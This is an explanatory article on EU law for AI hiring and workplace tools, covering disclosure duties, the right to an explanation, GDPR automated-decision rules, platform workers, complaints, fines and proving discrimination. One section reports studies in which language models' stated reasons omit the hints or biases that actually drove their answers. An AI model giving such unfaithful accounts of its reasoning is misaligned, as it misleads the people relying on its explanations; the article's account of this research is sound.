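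The GDPR has weaker rules on what happens after the assessment. It does not require the firm to plan a complaints procedure, and the assessment normally stays in the firm's own files. However, the firm must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives where appropriate. For a tool that ranks existing staff, this would usually mean consulting the works council or trade union. A careful employer could also add a list of affected groups and a route for complaints to the assessment, which would perhaps add a few pages.

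## Notice and explanation for candidates and workers

An impact assessment normally stays in the employer's files, so a rejected applicant learns nothing from it. The AI Act has separate duties to inform people, but of those that matter most in hiring, only the duty to disclose that someone is dealing with an AI system already applies. For now, applicants get more from the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

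### Who must inform whom

| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must disclose | Start date for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider informs the employer | How to interpret and use the system, and its limits | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(7) | The employer informs workers and their representatives | That the workers will be subject to a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
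| Article 26(11) | The employer informs anyone about whom the system makes or helps make decisions, including candidates | That they are subject to a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50(1) | The provider designs the system to inform the people who interact with it | That they are dealing with an AI system | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A vendor whose tool cannot explain a score might argue that it has nothing to describe.

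In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 13(1) also ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III. Those include the employer's duties under Article 26, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. An employer could therefore buy a tool with compliant instructions and still be unable to explain a rejection. Before signing a contract, it should ask what the tool can show about an individual score. Applicants have no right to see the instructions.

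### Disclosing that a candidate is talking to an AI

The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) covers chatbots that answer questions about a vacancy and voice agents that interview applicants. It does not cover the logistics firm's ranking tool, because applicants never interact with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude decision-support systems from the duty if people see only the output and cannot interact with the system. Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore does not require disclosure of the ranking tool, which rejects 950 people, to applicants.

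The guidelines are not binding. The Commission said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system by the first interaction at the latest. The European Commission considers several common forms of notice insufficient on their own:

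- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a vague name such as "assistant"
- a general statement that the website's services use AI
- a distinctive tone at the start of a phone call.

A voice interviewer should say at the start that it is an AI system. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, for example when the system talks to people with disabilities. The system must also disclose that it is an AI system when someone asks.

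Recruitment often mixes messages written by people and by software. If an AI agent emails an applicant to ask for a missing driving licence, it must disclose that it is an AI and for whom it is acting. This duty does not apply if a recruiter properly reviews an AI-written draft and sends it, but it still applies if a recruiter could have stepped in and did not.

The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. The Commission interprets this narrowly, but its examples include an internal HR assistant for properly trained staff who know that they are using AI. A new, untrained warehouse worker may not fit that description. Labelling the tool on screen would be easier than proving that everyone knew they were using AI.

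Employers have their own duties under other parts of Article 50. Angene (2026), in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, considers the deepfake rule directly relevant to employers. If the logistics firm gave its video interviewer the face and voice of its real HR manager, it would probably have to disclose that the video was artificial.

### Notice to workers and candidates

Under Article 26(7), before an employer starts using a high-risk system at the workplace, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to the system. The article does not require the employer to disclose the system's criteria, error rates or effects on pay.

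External applicants are not yet workers, so they depend on Article 26(11) for notice. It applies to systems that "assist in making decisions", so an employer must give notice even when a recruiter makes the final choice. Existing staff who apply for promotion should get notice under both Article 26(7) and Article 26(11). Article 26(11) also helps self-employed couriers, since a platform may argue that it is not their employer and owes them no notice under Article 26(7).

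Article 26(11) does not specify when the employer must give notice or what else to include, but Recital 93 adds that the information should cover the system's intended purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. A sensible notice on the application form might read: "An AI system will score your application, and the score affects whether a recruiter reads it. You may ask us to explain the decision." This would also give a disabled applicant the chance to ask for another form of assessment before the tool scores them. The European Commission allows an employer to combine this notice with the disclosure under Article 50.

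### Informing is not consulting

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers, which means telling them what the employer is going to do. It does not require consultation, which would involve an exchange of views and a dialogue.

Recital 92 of the AI Act presents the Act's notice requirement as a minimum for workplaces where other information and consultation duties do not apply. The Act leaves those duties intact, including those under Directive 2002/14/EC, which requires consultation on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how work is organised. Member states apply the directive either to businesses with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. The Act's Article 2(11) also allows stronger national laws and collective agreements.

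Belgium and Germany show how much depends on national law. In Belgium, Collective Agreement No. 39 of 1983 covers private employers with at least 50 workers. An employer that plans to introduce new technology with significant collective consequences must inform workers' representatives in writing at least three months beforehand and consult them, but they have no veto. The consequences count as significant only if they affect at least ten workers and at least half of those in an occupational category. A shift scheduler for the logistics firm's eighty drivers would probably meet this test, but a CV-ranking tool used by two recruiters would not, even if it assessed thousands of applicants.

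German works councils can block some systems. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court considers it sufficient that the technology is capable of such monitoring. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Other sections of the same law also affect AI:

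- **Selection rules:** The council must agree to guidelines for selecting people for recruitment, transfer or dismissal. Since 2021, this has expressly included guidelines drawn up with AI.
- **Expert help:** If the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary. The employer pays.
- **Individual hires:** In companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote in works council elections, the council must approve each hire, but may refuse only on the grounds listed in the law.

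A works council can therefore demand to know a ranking tool's criteria before it agrees to them as selection guidelines, which is far more than Article 26(7) offers. But its power does not cover every use of AI. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in their browsers. The court found no monitoring because the employer could not see how staff used it. If a recruiter ranks applicants through a private account, this rule on monitoring does not address the risk to those applicants.

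### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 is the only provision in the AI Act that gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation. It has five elements:

1. **A person affected by a decision.** This can be an applicant, an employee or a self-employed courier. The person has to ask, because the employer need not explain every rejection unprompted.
2. **A decision based on a high-risk system's output.** The system must be one listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. A person may have taken the final decision.
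3. **A serious effect.** The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Losing the chance of an interview very probably qualifies. Getting a later lunch break does not.
4. **A harm that the person perceives.** The person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They do not have to prove discrimination first.
5. **An explanation from the employer.** It must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

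The second element is likely to cause disputes because Article 86 refers to a decision taken "on the basis of" the output, whereas recital 171 describes one based "mainly" on it. An employer could rely on the recital when a recruiter considered the score alongside a CV and an interview. The article's wording should prevail, since a recital cannot narrow the text it explains. That wording is also more practical, because applicants cannot know how much weight the recruiter gave the score until the employer tells them.

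The article sets no deadline or form for the explanation and gives no right to have the decision reconsidered. Under Recital 171, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so "other candidates were a better match" would not be enough.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the European Parliament and Council did not postpone in the 2026 amendment, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But like the articles on conformity assessment, it almost certainly has no effect on hiring tools until the rules that classify them as high-risk apply.

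Article 111(2) exempts older systems from the whole Regulation, and the exemption protects employers as well as vendors. Employers using today's ranking tools would therefore be exempt from Article 86 unless the design changed significantly, even if those tools already counted as high-risk. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and the annex was not postponed, but this argument fails for tools already on the market.

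That exemption will continue after the delay ends. If the logistics firm still uses a ranking tool from 2027, unchanged, in 2032, it will not owe applicants a notice under Article 26(11) or an explanation under Article 86. An applicant who hears nothing will not be able to tell whether the firm used no AI, used an exempt tool or broke the law.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR applies regardless of when a vendor first sold its tool or whether the software is an AI system. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 names online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

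The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences of the processing. The employer normally has one month to answer.

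In December 2023, the Court of Justice decided in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that a score can itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

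The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

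In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

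Dun & Bradstreet also cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. The Court held that a company may not refuse on this ground alone. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A vendor's claim that its scoring method is confidential is therefore not enough to deny a candidate or worker an explanation.

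| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Based solely on automated processing, including scores on which others draw strongly | Based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
| Software covered | Any, including simple rules | High-risk AI systems only |
| Explanation | The logic actually applied, and the consequences | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |
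| Human review on request | Yes, for decisions based on a contract or consent | No |
| Deadline | One month, which the employer can extend by two | None stated |
| Effect on hiring tools | Already applies | From 2 December 2027, except for exempt older tools |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. In hiring, it will therefore mainly apply to decisions in which a recruiter plays a real part, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover those.

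### A ranking that the recruiter almost always follows

Suppose the logistics firm's recruiter always reads the top fifty applications on the list and never opens the other 950. The recruiter could look further down, and the firm's policy is that a person makes every decision.

For the 950 low-ranked applicants, the ranking is very probably an automated decision, because a low rank always leads to rejection. That link is even stronger than the one in SCHUFA. For the other fifty, a person has made the decisions if the recruiter reads the CVs and sometimes rejects applicants the tool ranked highly. The same recruitment round can therefore include automated decisions about some applicants and human decisions, informed by the tool, about others.

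The firm can point out that SCHUFA was about credit and that the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It can also argue that a rank, unlike a credit score, is not a judgement on one person, because it depends on who else applied. This last argument is weak, because a relative judgement can exclude someone just as effectively. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the national data protection authorities also said that human involvement counts only if the person can change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Someone who just clicks "confirm" on 950 rejections would not meet that test.

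Who must give the applicant an explanation also depends on whose decision it is. SCHUFA held its own data and sold scores to many banks, whereas the vendor of a ranking tool usually processes CVs on the employer's behalf, so the employer has to answer the applicant. A background-check company that combines its own records into a risk score is much closer to SCHUFA and may owe the applicant an explanation itself.

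If the rejections are automated decisions, the firm needs one of the three exceptions. Consent is a poor basis because someone who needs a job can hardly refuse freely. Necessity for a contract is more promising. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated means to remove irrelevant ones. A firm with 1,000 applications would find that harder to argue, because reading them all at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. Automatically rejecting applicants for a driving job who have no driving licence would also be an automated decision, but much easier to justify.

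Article 15 of the GDPR gives everyone a right to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a decision was automated. In the Nowak case of 2017, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. A score or an AI-written summary of a CV should be treated the same way. A copy of the summary could show an applicant, for example, that the tool missed a forklift permit listed on the CV.

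The Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its simplification package of November 2025, through a separate regulation from the one that amended the AI Act. The proposal would rewrite the right as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and specify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would weaken applicants' protection in hiring. The firm would no longer have to show that its recruiters could not read 1,000 applications. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but they would have to know about it and use it after being rejected.

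The proposal is not yet law. Jade Kowalski of the law firm DAC Beachcroft reported in *AI Act: enforced, delayed, and amended* that it was still before the European Parliament on 13 August 2026, with a committee decision pending and further negotiations likely.

### What a language model can explain

The reasons a language model gives for a candidate's score may not be what produced the score. If the model writes the score first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it. Writing the reasons first allows them to influence the score, but everything else in the CV, including the candidate's name, can still influence it too.

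Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned these influences and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

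Newer models that reason at length before answering had the same weakness. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, examined cases in which a model changed its answer to match a hint slipped into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The study used quiz questions and both models have since been superseded, but in Karvonen and Marks's experiment with CVs, the models' explanations also did not reveal their bias.

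Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an explanation legally has to describe the principles actually applied. An employer that forwards the model's own reasons cannot know whether they meet that standard. Those reasons may still help a recruiter find relevant passages in a CV.

One alternative is to limit what the model does. The model extracts facts from each CV, and a fixed rule turns them into a score. Suppose the logistics firm uses this rule for a warehouse job:

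| Criterion | Points | Facts extracted from one CV | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift permit | 30 | None found | 0 |
| Warehouse experience | 10 per year, up to 40 | Three years | 30 |
| Available for early shifts | 20 | Yes | 20 |
| Safety course | 10 | Completed | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **60** |

The explanation of this score is exact, because the table is the whole calculation. The applicant can also check the extracted facts, where the language model is most likely to have made a mistake. But a fixed rule ignores anything outside its criteria, such as five years of similar work in a bakery. The criteria can also be discriminatory, though everyone can see them.

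If the model gives an overall score directly, the employer can use a counterfactual test, which changes one fact in the CV and measures how the score changes. Suppose a CV averages 61 over ten runs, and 68 over ten more after the tester adds a forklift permit. If scores for the same CV vary with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.9. A gap of seven points is clearly real, while a gap of one point could easily be chance. If the cut-off was 65, the employer can truthfully say that the permit would have raised the applicant's score above it.

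This is close to the kind of explanation the Court suggested, and it works even if the vendor cannot see inside the model. But it shows only the effects of the changes the tester tries. If the tester never changes the name or the career gap, the explanation may mention the forklift permit and miss an unlawful factor. The test also has to use the model version that scored the applicant, so the vendor needs to keep that version for as long as applicants can ask for an explanation.

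### A model explanation

Suppose the applicant in the table asks the firm why it rejected the application. A short answer could read:

> We did not invite you to an interview for the post of warehouse worker. An AI tool extracted information from all 1,000 applications, and a fixed formula scored them on four criteria: a forklift permit, warehouse experience, availability for early shifts and a safety course. A recruiter then read the fifty applications with the highest scores. Yours scored 60 out of 100, and the lowest score among the fifty was 80, so no recruiter read your application. The tool recorded three years of warehouse experience, availability for early shifts and a completed safety course, but found no forklift permit. With a permit, you would have scored 90 and a recruiter would have read your application. If any of this is wrong, or you think we should consider something else,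 you can reply to this message. A recruiter who can change the decision will then read your full application and answer you within two weeks. You can also ask for a copy of the data we hold about you.

The most important sentence in the letter is the one stating that no recruiter read the application. Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role, and the letter would not provide it without this sentence. Many employers will want to leave the sentence out because it suggests that the rejection was an automated decision and needs a legal basis. An employer that is uncomfortable sending it should change its hiring procedure rather than remove the sentence.

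A review must also be able to change the outcome. Once the firm has filled the job, a recruiter can correct the candidate's record but cannot offer an interview. The firm should therefore send rejections, with at least a brief explanation, while it can still invite another candidate to interview.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is due to give people who work through digital platforms more detailed rights. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. If a state has missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform.

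The directive covers automated systems that monitor platform workers or take or support decisions significantly affecting them. These systems need not use AI, so simple counts like Deliveroo's would be covered. Its main rules on algorithmic management also protect genuinely self-employed people. They go further than the AI Act in several ways:

- **Notice:** The platform must disclose the main parameters of its decision-making systems and their relative importance. People going through recruitment also have a right to information about the systems used in it.
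- **Human decisions:** A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.
- **Reasons:** The platform must explain decisions that a system took or supported. For a suspension, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect.
- **Review:** A worker can ask the platform to review a decision and must get a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.

Under these rules, the tutoring platform that suspends anyone rated below 4 for three weeks would need a person to decide on each suspension, and would have to give the tutor the reasons on the day the suspension began. If software cut the hours of a teacher at an ordinary language school, the teacher would have no equivalent rights under EU law, although the effect on their income could be the same.

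On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament called on the Commission to close this gap by proposing a directive on algorithmic management covering all workplaces. Parliament asked for rights to information and consultation, human oversight of important decisions and limits on the data employers may process. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, but it is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the law. That month, the Commission began consulting trade unions and employers' organisations on a planned Quality Jobs Act. The consultation includes algorithmic management, and the Commission scheduled a proposal for the act for late 2026.

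A new law could give most employees rights that existing laws do not, such as written reasons by the day a decision takes effect and a reply to a request for review within a fixed time. Opponents can point out that the GDPR, the AI Act and Directive 2002/14/EC already overlap, and that employers have not yet had to apply the AI Act's main rules. That is a fair reason to avoid a fourth set of notices, but a weaker argument against the additional rights.

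## Complaints, penalties and proving discrimination

An explanation may satisfy a rejected applicant or confirm her suspicions. Suppose that in 2028 Amina, who is of Moroccan origin, applies for a warehouse job at the Belgian logistics firm. She has a forklift permit and five years of experience. The ranking tool, which went on sale that year, places her 400th, so no recruiter reads her application. A former colleague with a Flemish name, the same permit and two years of experience gets an interview.

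Amina has four routes, and she can use several at once.

| Route | What it can lead to | Compensation for Amina? | Open in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Correction or withdrawal of the tool; fines | No | Only for rules that already apply, such as the bans |
| Data protection authority | An order to disclose her data or to stop or change the processing; fines | No | Yes |
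| Equality body | Mediation, an opinion or support in court; in some countries, a binding decision | Rarely, but it can help her reach a settlement | Yes |
| Court | An order to stop the discrimination; damages | Yes | Yes |

### What each authority can do

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the authority can demand the vendor's documentation and its training, validation and test data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

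This could help later applicants, but it does little for Amina. The authority has to take her complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and gives her no right to a decision. She gets little in return for the kind of complaint that the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

If an AI lab supplied both the model and the hiring system, Amina would complain to the AI Office instead. The Commission has opened an online complaint tool for such cases, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

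A data protection authority has more duties to her under the GDPR. It must tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing, and she can go to court if it does not. It can order the firm to hand over her score or to stop rejecting people automatically without a legal basis. It can also fine the firm, but she would have to ask a court for compensation.

Unia is the Belgian equality body for complaints about ethnic origin, and the successor to the organisation that sued Feryn. It can mediate between Amina and the firm, and can sue with her consent. Two EU directives adopted in 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, including powers to investigate complaints and to act in court. Member states had to write the directives into national law by 19 June 2026.

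### Fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three maximum fines. Each is a fixed amount or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

- €35 million or 7% for banned practices, such as inferring workers' emotions
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most duties of providers and employers, including the high-risk duties and the duty to disclose a chatbot
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

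For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, the next size class up, except for banned practices. The table shows the maximum fine for three companies alongside the GDPR's highest ceiling, €20 million or 4% of turnover, which applies to unlawful automated decisions.

| Breach | Small firm, turnover €40 million | Small mid-cap, turnover €120 million | Large firm, turnover €2 billion |
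|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €2.8 million | €35 million | €140 million |
| High-risk duty | €1.2 million | €3.6 million | €60 million |
| Misleading information | €0.4 million | €1.2 million | €20 million |
| Unlawful automated decision under the GDPR | €20 million | €20 million | €80 million |

The AI Act's maximum fine for employers who breach the high-risk duties is therefore lower than the maximum they already face under the GDPR. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. Authorities must consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, how much harm they suffered, and whether another authority has already fined the company for the same conduct. Member states decide to what extent public bodies can be fined.

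The €15 million ceiling does not cover breaches of Article 86, the right to an explanation, or Article 27, the fundamental rights impact assessment. If the logistics firm ignores Amina's request for an explanation, any penalty depends on Belgian law. But if it fails to tell her that a high-risk system is scoring her, the €15 million ceiling applies, because that duty is in Article 26. These priorities are strange, since an explanation is more useful to an applicant than a notice.

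### Which countries have appointed authorities

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) counted only eight countries on the European Commission's list of national contact points. The Commission's page listed three of the eight appointments as still awaiting final adoption.

A survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that, by 17 June 2026, nine countries had appointed both authorities the Act requires, twelve had made partial progress and six had appointed none. Belgium was among the six, although its government had said it expected to choose the telecoms regulator. On 29 July, Germany's implementing law made the Federal Network Agency both the market surveillance authority and the central complaints body, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in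 AI Regulation monitoring*.

Appointing an authority does not guarantee that it will be effective. Moraht's *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (2026) reported in August that the German government planned no extra posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's work on digital services and platforms, despite the agency's new tasks. The Future of Life Institute lists three Danish market surveillance authorities under a 2025 law, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. The 2025 law may not cover the rules that took effect in August.

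The Commission can start infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline. The delay has done limited harm in hiring so far because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. But the bans already apply, so an employee whose manager uses emotion-reading software needs an authority to complain to now. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the bans would begin that day.

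### How an equality body can look inside the tool

Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, access to the documents that companies keep under the AI Act. Since the 2026 amendment, these bodies must send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the vendor or employer if it does not already have them. This means a vendor does not have to answer several bodies separately. By June 2026 all 27 member states had named their fundamental rights bodies, but the 20 that Belgium had named had no market surveillance authority to ask.

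If the documents are not enough to settle the matter, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The authority must closely involve the equality body in the test. This may be the most useful power in the Act for Amina, because she has no access to the tool and could not run such a test herself. Suppose the authority runs a paired-CV test with Moroccan and Flemish names on 200 CVs. In 18 pairs, only the Flemish version makes the shortlist, and in four, only the Moroccan version does. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

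The equality body may not be free to share what it learns. Article 78 requires it to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the Act does not specify when the body may submit a vendor's documents to a court.

### The burden of proof

A claimant normally has to prove her case. In discrimination cases, the EU's equality directives divide the task:

1. Amina establishes facts from which a court may presume that the firm discriminated. She must prove these facts, but not the discrimination itself.
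2. The firm must then prove that it did not discriminate. It could show that her origin played no part in the score, or justify a criterion that puts people of foreign origin at a disadvantage.
3. If the firm cannot prove this, Amina wins.

The rule does not apply in criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts.

Once the burden has shifted, an opaque tool becomes a problem for the employer. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in the 1989 Danfoss case, which concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. If women showed that they earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A firm that cannot explain how its tool scored Amina would struggle at step two.

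Amina would have difficulty with the first step. She knows that one colleague with less experience did better, but a single comparison is weak evidence because the two CVs may have differed in other ways. She does not know how the other 998 applicants did.

### The Meister judgment

Galina Meister, a systems engineer of Russian origin, had the same difficulty. In 2006 she applied to the German company Speech Design for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised the job again and rejected her a second time. It never gave a reason. Meister alleged discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person who got the job.

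In April 2012, the Court of Justice held in case C-415/10 that the EU's anti-discrimination directives gave a rejected job applicant no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else. However, a company's refusal to disclose any information can be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. The national court could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had twice declined to interview her. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013.

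Article 86 puts Amina in a better position than Meister in one respect: the logistics firm would break the law by ignoring her request, whereas Speech Design had no duty under the directives to explain itself. A court could reasonably give the firm's silence more weight than Speech Design's. But Article 86 covers only the decision about Amina, so she would not learn how the tool scored others, which is the kind of information Meister wanted about her rival.

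### Using the AI Act's records as evidence

| Record | What it could show | How Amina might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of her data under the GDPR | Her score, and any facts the tool misread | By asking the firm |
| Explanation under Article 86 | What part the score played in her rejection | By asking the firm |
| Logs | Which version of the tool scored her | By court order, if national law allows it |
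| The vendor's bias tests | How the tool treats applicants of foreign origin as a group | By court order, or indirectly through the equality body |
| Instructions for use | Known weaknesses, and sometimes results for particular groups | By court order, or indirectly through the equality body |

The bias tests could be decisive. If they showed that the tool selected 14% of applicants of foreign origin and 20% of others, as in the earlier example of 1,000 applications, a court could well presume indirect discrimination. The firm would then have to justify the criteria that caused the gap, and the same tests might show that a less harmful version of the tool was available.

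However, the AI Act gives Amina no right to see logs, tests or instructions, so she depends on national rules about evidence, which differ widely. The vendor may never have tested for ethnic bias, because Article 4a allows it to use data on ethnic origin but doesn't require it to. A test across hundreds of employers may be weak evidence about this vacancy. The firm has to keep its logs for only six months, so Amina should ask it in writing, as soon as possible, to preserve them. If the tool were old enough to be exempt from the Act, most of these records might not exist.

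A customer facing a presumption of discrimination needs evidence to rebut it, and a vendor that never tested for bias has none to offer. Avoiding tests because the results could help a claimant would therefore be short-sighted.

People inside the company may know more. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act, which could cover a recruiter who reports a pattern in the rankings. Some countries also give staff stronger rights to information. Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 gives firms 30 working days to answer existing workers' requests about algorithms (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*). That could help an employee passed over for promotion by a tool, but not an outside applicant like Amina.

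### Compensation and the withdrawn liability directive

The equality directives require sanctions to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but leave the details to member states. In Belgium, a victim of discrimination in employment can claim a lump sum of six months' gross pay, or three months' if the employer proves that it would have rejected the victim even without the discrimination. On a salary of €2,800 a month, Amina could get €16,800, or €8,400 if the employer proves this. EU law does not require the court to order the employer to hire her.

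She could also seek damages under the GDPR, for which she must show a breach, harm and a link between them. The Court of Justice made this somewhat easier with its September 2025 ruling in Quirin Privatbank (C-655/23). A bank employee had sent a message about an applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person. The Court held that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as harm if the applicant proves that she had them and that the breach caused them.

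Suing the vendor would be harder, because the equality directives are aimed mainly at employers. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system if the claimant had a plausible case. If a company refused, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

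For Amina, the greater loss is the disclosure rule. Equality law already shifts the burden of proof to her employer, but only if she can first obtain the facts. The new Product Liability Directive does not replace that rule for discrimination claims. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but compensates for injury, property damage and loss of data. A recital states that discrimination alone does not give rise to liability under the directive.

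### Recent cases

The most important recent decisions on automated hiring and management rest on older laws.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in the way Facebook distributed job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had placed test advertisements without choosing an audience by sex. Facebook showed a receptionist vacancy almost entirely to women and a mechanic vacancy almost entirely to men. The French equality body reached a similar conclusion later that year. Neither decision is binding. Global Witness could gather this evidence because anyone can buy a Facebook advertisement and see statistics about its audience. Outsiders cannot get such statistics about a ranking tool used inside a company.

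The largest penalty concerned Uber's treatment of its drivers. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and for giving too little information about profiling. Duman (2026), in *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine*, writes that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human review. Article 22 also protects job applicants, so the case is relevant to employers that let software reject applications nobody has read. Smaller companies have been fined too. The French authority fined EXTIA, which recruits IT and engineering consultants, €300,000, according to CNIL's *Failure to respect the rights of individuals*.

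More cases about recruitment may follow. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities all examine the same topic. They are expected to check whether human review is real and whether candidates can access their data. Most of this work will take place before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

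### Can a product-safety law protect fundamental rights?

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as "a product safety legislation at heart". Critics consider this a poor way to protect people like Amina. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The Act treats a hiring tool as a product that its vendor must make safe before sale.
2. Whether a rejection violates someone's rights depends on the job, the applicant and the employer's reasons, which nobody can fully assess before sale.
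3. The vendor itself judges whether the tool is safe enough.
4. Private standards bodies fill in what "safe enough" means, including how much bias is acceptable.
5. The people harmed have few rights under the Act to challenge the result.
6. A tool can therefore pass its assessment and still violate people's rights, while those people can do little about it.

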